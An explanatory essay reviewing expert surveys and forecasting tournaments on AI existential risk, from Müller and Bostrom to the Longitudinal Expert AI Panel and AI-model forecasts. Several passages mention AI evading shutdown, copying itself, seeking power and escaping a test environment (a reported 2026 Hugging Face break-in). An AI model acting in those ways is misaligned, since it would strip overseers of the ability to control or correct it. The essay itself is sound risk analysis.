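In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 of them (31%) replied. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to assume that such AI would exist one day, and to give the probability that other AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30 years. In a separate question, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

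The superintelligence figures in the table are medians, and the catastrophe figures are averages.

| Group | Replies | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
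| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

Most respondents therefore thought a jump to superintelligence within two years was unlikely. The two groups that gave it higher probabilities also gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. We would expect this if belief in a fast takeoff raises a person's p(doom), but four groups are too few to establish that, and a pattern among groups may not hold for individuals. The people at the AGI conferences may have expected AI to have larger effects, good or bad. They also gave extremely good outcomes a higher probability, 28% compared with 20% from the most-cited authors.

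They were also the most likely to reply, making up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of respondents. This raised the overall average for catastrophe to 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would have given about 12%.

Müller and Bostrom added the 13% that respondents gave to "on balance bad" outcomes to the 18% they gave to extremely bad ones, and put the chance of either at 31%. This is an average probability, not the share of experts who expected things to go badly.

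Some people objected to the survey, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, who refused to take part and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away too, so they picked 28 people at random who hadn't replied and pressed them to do so. Only three did. Their answers gave no sign that sceptics had been missing, but three people are too few to settle the matter, and Müller and Bostrom compared only their predicted dates for human-level AI, not their views on the danger.

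### Do AI researchers expect an explosion?

AI Impacts has helped run three larger surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which went in 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which went to authors from five conferences and a journal, who were paid $50 each. A peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in October 2025, also covers the 2022 survey.

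All three surveys define high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One question set out the argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The question ended, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

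In 2016, 12% of respondents said the intelligence-explosion argument was quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% "about even" (a 41% to 60% chance), 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Half therefore chose one of the two unlikely options, compared with 29% who chose one of the two likely ones, and the median was on the border between "unlikely" and "about even". In 2022 and 2023 the median was "about even", so at least half of respondents each year gave the argument a 41% chance or better.

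Two further questions asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived. All the figures below the response rate are medians.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | about even | about even | about even |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
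| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Long-run outcome extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Researchers seem much more open to an intelligence explosion in the third row than in the fourth or sixth. This is probably partly because the argument uses the word "could", so a person can accept it while thinking the feedback probably won't be that strong. The argument also allows up to five years, rather than two. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. None of the questions covered whether a single project would leave the others behind, so the answers don't show what researchers think about FOOM.

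The questions also measure from too late a point. An explosion could begin as soon as AI can do AI research, even if it still can't wire a house. Many respondents seem to have thought that AI research would be one of the last jobs to go. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task within 45 years. For the job of AI researcher, however, the median estimates were 80 years among people who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. Those answers contradict each other, since AI research consists of tasks. In 2023, respondents had to name a job that machines would take over last, and the most common category was computing and mathematics.

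If AI research is the last work to be automated, an explosion can hardly start until machines have taken over nearly everything else. The 2026 evidence from Anthropic suggests a different order, since METR guessed that AI was already responsible for most of the company's speed-up while people still did most of the world's jobs. The 2023 respondents also gave an even chance that within 19 years AI could carry out a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers were still rejecting AI-written papers in 2026, but Sherburn had by then found a model that chose experiments more efficiently than experts. The survey closed in October 2023, so it can't show what researchers now think of such results.

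### Why the median is 5% and the mean 16%

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The most common version asked how likely future advances in AI were to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

The question drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. For example, if ten researchers answered 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%, with the two highest answers making up almost three-quarters of the total. If those two answers were both 20% instead, the mean would fall to 8.3% and the median would stay the same.

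The median describes the typical researcher. The mean, a 16.2% chance of catastrophe, is more useful to someone who has no idea which researcher to believe, because it is the answer they would get on average by picking one at random. Neither figure measures how much the researchers disagree. The middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the respondents said 19% or more.

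The wording of the question made some difference.

| What the 2023 respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines can do every task | 5% | 9% | 38% |

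Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability can't logically be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers, not in any one person's. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The doubling of the median also exaggerates the difference. Hardly anyone chose a figure between 5% and 10%, so a rise from 47% to 51% in the share who said at least 10% was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

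The last row is also odd because it has the lowest mean, even though respondents were asked to assume that extremely capable AI exists, which should make a catastrophe more likely. They had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and giving some of it to the good outcomes probably lowered their figure for the worst one.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers as a group came to expect advanced AI sooner but did not raise their estimates of the danger. The year by which they saw an even chance of machines that could do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The median estimates for extinction did not change, and the mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

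The researchers also disagreed about whether speed is dangerous. Grace and colleagues asked them which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Many of those who chose faster progress must have seen some risk of extinction, so they presumably thought that speed would add little to that risk or that the benefits were worth it.

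The median respondent thought it less likely than not that even some of the leading AI systems of 2043 would take actions to gain power, so researchers were not necessarily picturing an AI that seizes power. About half of the respondents gave extinction a probability that most people would find alarming, yet 55% said that people's worries about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

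Grace and colleagues compared the answers by region, seniority and type of employer, but not by belief in an intelligence explosion. Somebody could still make that comparison, because the anonymised data are public and everyone who judged the explosion argument also estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome. About 300 people judged the argument in 2023, which is enough to detect any large difference between believers and sceptics.

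### What can a survey with a 15% response rate show?

The 85% of researchers who did not answer the 2023 survey might think very differently from those who did. In the most extreme case, all of them would have put the chance of extinction at zero, making the median zero and the mean about 2.4%. Even then, roughly 1,200 published AI researchers would have given a probability of at least 10%, so the worry would extend beyond a few famous people.

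The true figures are probably much closer to the published ones. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, which gave worried people little reason to answer more often than others. Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about samples of people who did and didn't reply. People in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, but industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extinction. Highly cited researchers also replied less often, but their answers were much the same as everyone else's. These checks can't rule out a difference in something nobody looked up, such as how much people had read about AI risk.

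Other surveys suggest that the figure depends on who is asked and when. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey that asked machine learning researchers the same question about long-run outcomes. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, with a 20% response rate. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of researchers in the field took part, and agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible doesn't commit a respondent to a particular probability.

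### What do AI safety researchers think?

People who work on AI risk give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the figures also include the risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

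The respondents do not represent AI experts in general. People who think the risk is tiny seldom choose to work on it or travel to a summit about it, and some who did attend may have preferred to keep their answers private. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended essays promoting some of those ideas, and then polled them. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

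Respondents also understood the question in different ways. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The survey had no question about an intelligence explosion. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

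Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's 2021 survey of safety researchers comes closest to testing how much their fears depend on an intelligence explosion. Respondents disagreed about how an AI catastrophe would happen, and the median probability they gave to a superintelligence suddenly overpowering humanity was about the same as for war or misuse. So the typical respondent did not regard a sudden takeover as the main danger. An explosion could still contribute to the other risks, because AI that improved very quickly could also start a war or help someone to misuse it.

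Published estimates can influence later ones. In November 2026 Kauk reported that 241 language models gave a median p(doom) of 10%. This is hardly independent support for the human estimates, because language models learn from human-written text and were probably repeating figures from published polls. People who have read those polls may also repeat their figures.

### Are worried researchers better informed?

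In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated whether sceptics know less about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Respondents rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The questionnaire didn't ask for a p(doom), despite the paper's title.

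Of the respondents, 43% agreed with that statement, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible because a person can think that others exaggerate the risks and still want researchers to take them seriously.

One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew that term well,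 15% thought people could always just turn off AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But worry could equally lead people to read about AI safety. The sample also included about ten AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had found through an AI safety fellowship. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the other participants, so they could account for much of the correlation between familiarity and worry.

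The AI Impacts results have the same ambiguity. The median probability of extinction was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is hard to reconcile with another of their tables, which gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, so the extinction medians are safer to rely on.

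Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading about AI risk changes respondents' opinions. Respondents rated the nine statements, read a short text, and rated them again. Some read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation of why AI might pursue the wrong goals, and others read a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect. If respondents were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, a clear summary of one should have changed more minds. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, since years of study might have more effect.

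## What do forecasters say when progress is assumed to be slow or fast?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade each other. Four months of discussion changed people's minds about AI risk hardly more than Field's short texts did. The institute has since asked forecasters to suppose that AI progress is slow or rapid. The typical expert's probability of an AI catastrophe is five to twelve times as high when progress is assumed to be rapid as when it is assumed to be slow.

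### The 2022 tournament

About half of the participants were experts on AI or other threats to humanity. The rest were superforecasters, people whose predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two, had been unusually accurate. Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in discussion with teammates.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so for forecasts about years after 2030 the organisers asked participants to predict what other experts and superforecasters would say. They rewarded the closest predictions and also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

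Forecasters in the tournament answered separate questions about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities that AI would cause each.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
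| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These figures are separate from the tournament's totals for all causes, which include nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports those totals: the median expert gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gives 9% and 1%. Quoting the 6% as the experts' p(doom) from AI would double their actual estimate.

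Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. One sceptical argument was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to spend the many resources needed to kill them all. Arguments about speed came mostly from the worried side. Some teams argued that AI might improve itself to a very high level very quickly, that people might then get only a few chances to align it, and that they would find it hard to stay in control. Hadshar lists no arguments against the sudden arrival of such AI, but many participants gave such low estimates that they must have doubted it would happen or thought people would survive it.

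Neither side persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

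Participants who commented on the announcement also blamed the format. They had argued in written comment threads, mostly with strangers they knew only by username. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The people who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though that group included only five experts. Hadshar cautions against giving this much weight, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the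 38 nearer-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so those results don't favour either group's risk estimates.

In a questionnaire after the tournament, participants gave forecasts assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction by AI. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

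These increases may be partly due to a change in wording. The tournament question covered only extinction caused by AI, but the later one, as Hadshar quotes it, was about the probability of "human extinction" from any cause. The new medians of 1% and 6% are the same as the tournament's totals for all causes, so assuming AGI may have raised the forecasts by less than it appears.

The questionnaire also asked about a world where global output grows by more than 15% in a single year, which is closer to an explosion. The superforecasters again said 1%, while the AI experts said 3%, half their figure for AGI. Only 23 AI experts answered, but they don't seem to have seen very fast economic growth as the main danger.

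### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks discussing AI with 11 experts who were worried about it. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

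They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this more narrowly than most people do, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of AI would not qualify.

The median sceptic started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%, though not necessarily because the sceptics were persuasive. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well.

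The institute asked both groups to look for cruxes, which are events that would change their minds. Most of these would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding being shut down. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. Worried participants would become somewhat less worried if AI progressed for years without such a demonstration.

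Even so, the institute calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The average effect is small because people seldom expect to see the evidence that would change their minds the most. But a single event can have a larger effect. In one of the institute's illustrations, a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. Their estimate drops to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't.

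The groups also differed on what would change their forecasts. Worried participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies and whether AI would try to gain power. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted, though it involved escaping a test environment rather than evading shutdown.

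Expected speed explains part of the disagreement. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. They differed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force that decides what happens in the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

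The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they expected centuries to pass between AI that outthinks people and AI that runs the world. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities and would still need people for a long tail of tasks. The worried participants reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

The question about the main force in the world is an imperfect measure of takeoff speed. A commenter asked whether it covered people who follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully represent their interests. A participant who thought it did could have named an early date without expecting anything like an intelligence explosion.

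The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median worried participant 40%, that AI would have one of several very bad effects within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and widespread misery. The gap shrank both because the period was longer and because the list of effects was broader, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

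The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The institute didn't calculate how much of the gap each disagreement explained. Short-term speed seems to explain little of it, since neither AI's economic effects in the next few years nor progress in many of its abilities was a strong crux.

One sceptic thought the difference between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die mattered less than it seemed, because both called for the same policies.

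### What if AI can do almost everything by 2030?

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) addresses the speed of AI progress more directly. Its 339 experts answer a new set of questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

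The panel's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its main question was how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists answered once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The conditional figures in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The middle row, from a later comparison by the institute, gives the experts' medians when they made no assumption about speed.

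| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid compared with slow | 12.5 times | 5 times | 5 times |

The institute summarised the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than twelve times the slow one. A likely reason is that AI in the slow scenario is still too weak in 2030 to kill hundreds of millions of people, but has decades to become dangerous after that. The exact 2030 ratio deserves little weight, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If the median for slow progress had been 0.1%, the ratio would have been 10.

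In percentage points, the differences are larger for later dates. Rapid progress adds about 0.9 points to the risk by 2030, 4 by 2050 and 8 by 2100. In the terms of Maya and Tom's example, the median panelist's gap is 8 points. If the alternative were slow progress, raising their probability of rapid progress from 40% to 70% would add only about 2.4 points to their risk for 2100.

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. An earlier description of this scenario included AI that writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. Both scenarios describe what AI can do at a reasonable cost, whether or not companies use it or governments allow it.

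The rapid scenario specifies how capable AI is at a certain date, not how it got there or whether progress is still accelerating, so it isn't the same as an intelligence explosion. AI that does years of research in weeks would probably speed up AI research too, but more chips and human ingenuity could in principle produce the same abilities without much feedback. An explosion could also begin in 2035, after slow progress until 2030, and panelists would have to include its dangers in their "slow" figures. Or one could begin in 2029 with AI that is excellent at research but poor at physical tasks, which would not fully match the rapid scenario. The fivefold difference is therefore not an estimate of the difference between P(doom | E) and P(doom | not E).

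The slow scenario may be out of date. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, quotes the scenario from the panel's first survey, in which AI in 2030 can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The post argues that this is far too much progress for a scenario called slow, and that it left people who expected AI to stagnate with no suitable option. One of the survey's authors replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. A year later, the longest time horizon of any public model on METR's tasks was more than three times as long as those jobs. METR's tasks have checkable answers, which many freelance jobs don't, and the scenario also requires household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. But at least in software, AI seems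 to have passed the slow scenario's 2030 level four years early.

It is hard to tell how likely the panel considers the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave it a 23% chance, against 28% for the slow one. But the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, and that percentage is not the probability of the scenario. A person who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and a person who is 51% sure of it would both answer 30%. The institute changed the wording of its report after critics pointed this out.

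Other answers suggest that most panelists thought AI was unlikely to be able to do almost everything by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. The report's definition of AGI left out physical work, so it was easier to meet than the rapid scenario.

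### Smaller disasters and other kinds of harm

The panel gave catastrophe a low probability, but its experts and superforecasters thought AI would probably cause serious harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. The public gave such an event a 35% chance.

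In their written reasons, panelists on both sides agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm would reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected earlier disasters to lead to protective laws before that happened. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

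The assumed speed of progress affected forecasts of cybercrime losses much less than forecasts of catastrophe. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it was rapid.

The catastrophe question also leaves out harms that could greatly affect someone's p(doom). Gradual disempowerment, or a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent, could ruin humanity's future even if fewer than a tenth of the population died. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

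Experts thought rapid progress would make AI the main source of catastrophic risk. Assuming rapid progress, their median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30% to AI. Some panelists who gave high shares argued that AI was becoming so involved in everything that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If a terrorist group used a chatbot to plan an attack with a virus, people could agree about what happened but disagree about whether to count it as an AI catastrophe.

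### Asking language models instead

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI systems. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), every week each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. Human experts would be unlikely to agree to forecast that often.

The first ensemble in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) consisted of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their median forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity, was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than twice the LEAP experts' overall medians and slightly higher than the experts' forecasts for rapid progress.

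The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). These forecasts are less independent than those of four people would be, because two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four can access published estimates, including LEAP's, before answering.

In AIRO, each model forecasts the highest score that any AI will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months. The median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then estimates the risk again assuming faster progress, with a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level it gives a one in four chance of exceeding. Under this assumption, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

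This factor is much smaller than LEAP's, but the two aren't directly comparable. AIRO's condition, a somewhat better test score next March, would be a far smaller surprise than LEAP's, which is AI that can do almost everything by 2030. AIRO also compares high capability with the models' ordinary forecast rather than with slow progress, as LEAP's factor does. Comparing rapid progress with the LEAP experts' ordinary forecast gives a factor of about 3.3, since their estimate for 2030 rises from 0.3% to 1%.

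Another reason to be careful with the 1.42 is that models have had trouble with conditional questions. The best models now match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that models did significantly worse when the institute tested them on conditional ones roughly a year earlier. They didn't seem to fully understand what they were supposed to assume. The forecasting researchers Alexander spoke to believed that models had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

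### Does speed itself cause the extra risk?

Even a perfect conditional forecast would not show how much faster progress adds to the danger. Alexander gives the example of forecasters in 2025 who say that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The Democrats might win because the economy is already bad, and it might then stay bad whoever wins. In that case the forecast would be correct, but it would not be a reason to vote against them.

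Something similar could explain the LEAP results. Suppose there is an even chance that AI companies end up in a reckless race. Progress is rapid in 90% of the futures with a race and 10% of those without one. The risk of catastrophe is 10% with a race and 1% without, and speed makes no difference to it. Forecasters who knew all this would reason as follows:

Risk if progress is rapid = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%

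Risk if progress is slow = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

These figures nearly match the panel's for 2100, including the fivefold difference, even though speed causes none of the danger in this example and rapid progress is only a sign that companies are racing and cutting corners. The panelists' written reasons show that they thought speed was dangerous in itself, but the survey doesn't show how much of the difference comes from that belief.

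Comparing the two forecasts can also make fast progress look safer than it is. Progress might be slow because a war has destroyed chip factories, which would make the slow future more dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI's speed. Or progress might be fast because researchers had found a reliable method of alignment and could safely let AI do more of the work.

Whether this matters depends on what someone wants to know. A person who learns in 2030 that progress has been rapid can use the conditional forecast as it stands, because it already accounts for what rapid progress reveals about the world. But a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know how its action would change the risk. In the example, a law that slowed progress without reducing the recklessness would leave the risk at 10% in the futures with a race, not lower it to 1.9%.

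Alexander describes a possible remedy, asking for many more conditional forecasts. Forecasters could estimate the risk under rapid and slow progress, both in a world with a race and in a world without one. In the example, their estimates for rapid and slow progress would match within each world. But ten such factors with two values each make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people. A language model could produce forecasts for all of them at a modest cost. At least one company already offers something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

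To find out, the institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing, and play it forward many times to see what difference the change makes. They can then compare the results with the models' predictions. Alexander admits that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but hopes that the differences in accuracy between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts will be similar in both.

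## Can these probabilities be trusted and used?

Replaying a game like *Freeciv* can show whether a forecaster reasons well about cause and effect, but nobody can replay the real world to check whether a p(doom) of 10% was right. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore such figures. Defenders reply that governments have to act on some view of the risk anyway, and that stating that view as a number makes it clear enough to dispute.

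### The case against using them in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government, unlike a company, can't act on a hunch, because it owes its citizens an explanation. If it bans the open release of AI models because of a 10% risk, it has to be able to explain where the 10% came from. They see only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and think all three fail for extinction by AI.

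Forecasters usually estimate a probability by counting past cases, as car insurers do. The estimate depends on which cases they consider similar. For car accidents, that choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, noted that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation or as a country withdrawing from an international agreement. For AI catastrophe, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps anyone judge whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

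A forecaster can also derive a probability from theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones, from which they can work out how often large ones should occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming it would match the human brain's, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control AGI.

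That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anybody might offer about superintelligent AI.

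Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy, the usual basis for trusting a forecaster, can't show whether to trust their estimates of very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. To be reasonably sure which is better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome. So a forecaster could have an excellent record and still overstate some risks ten-thousandfold.

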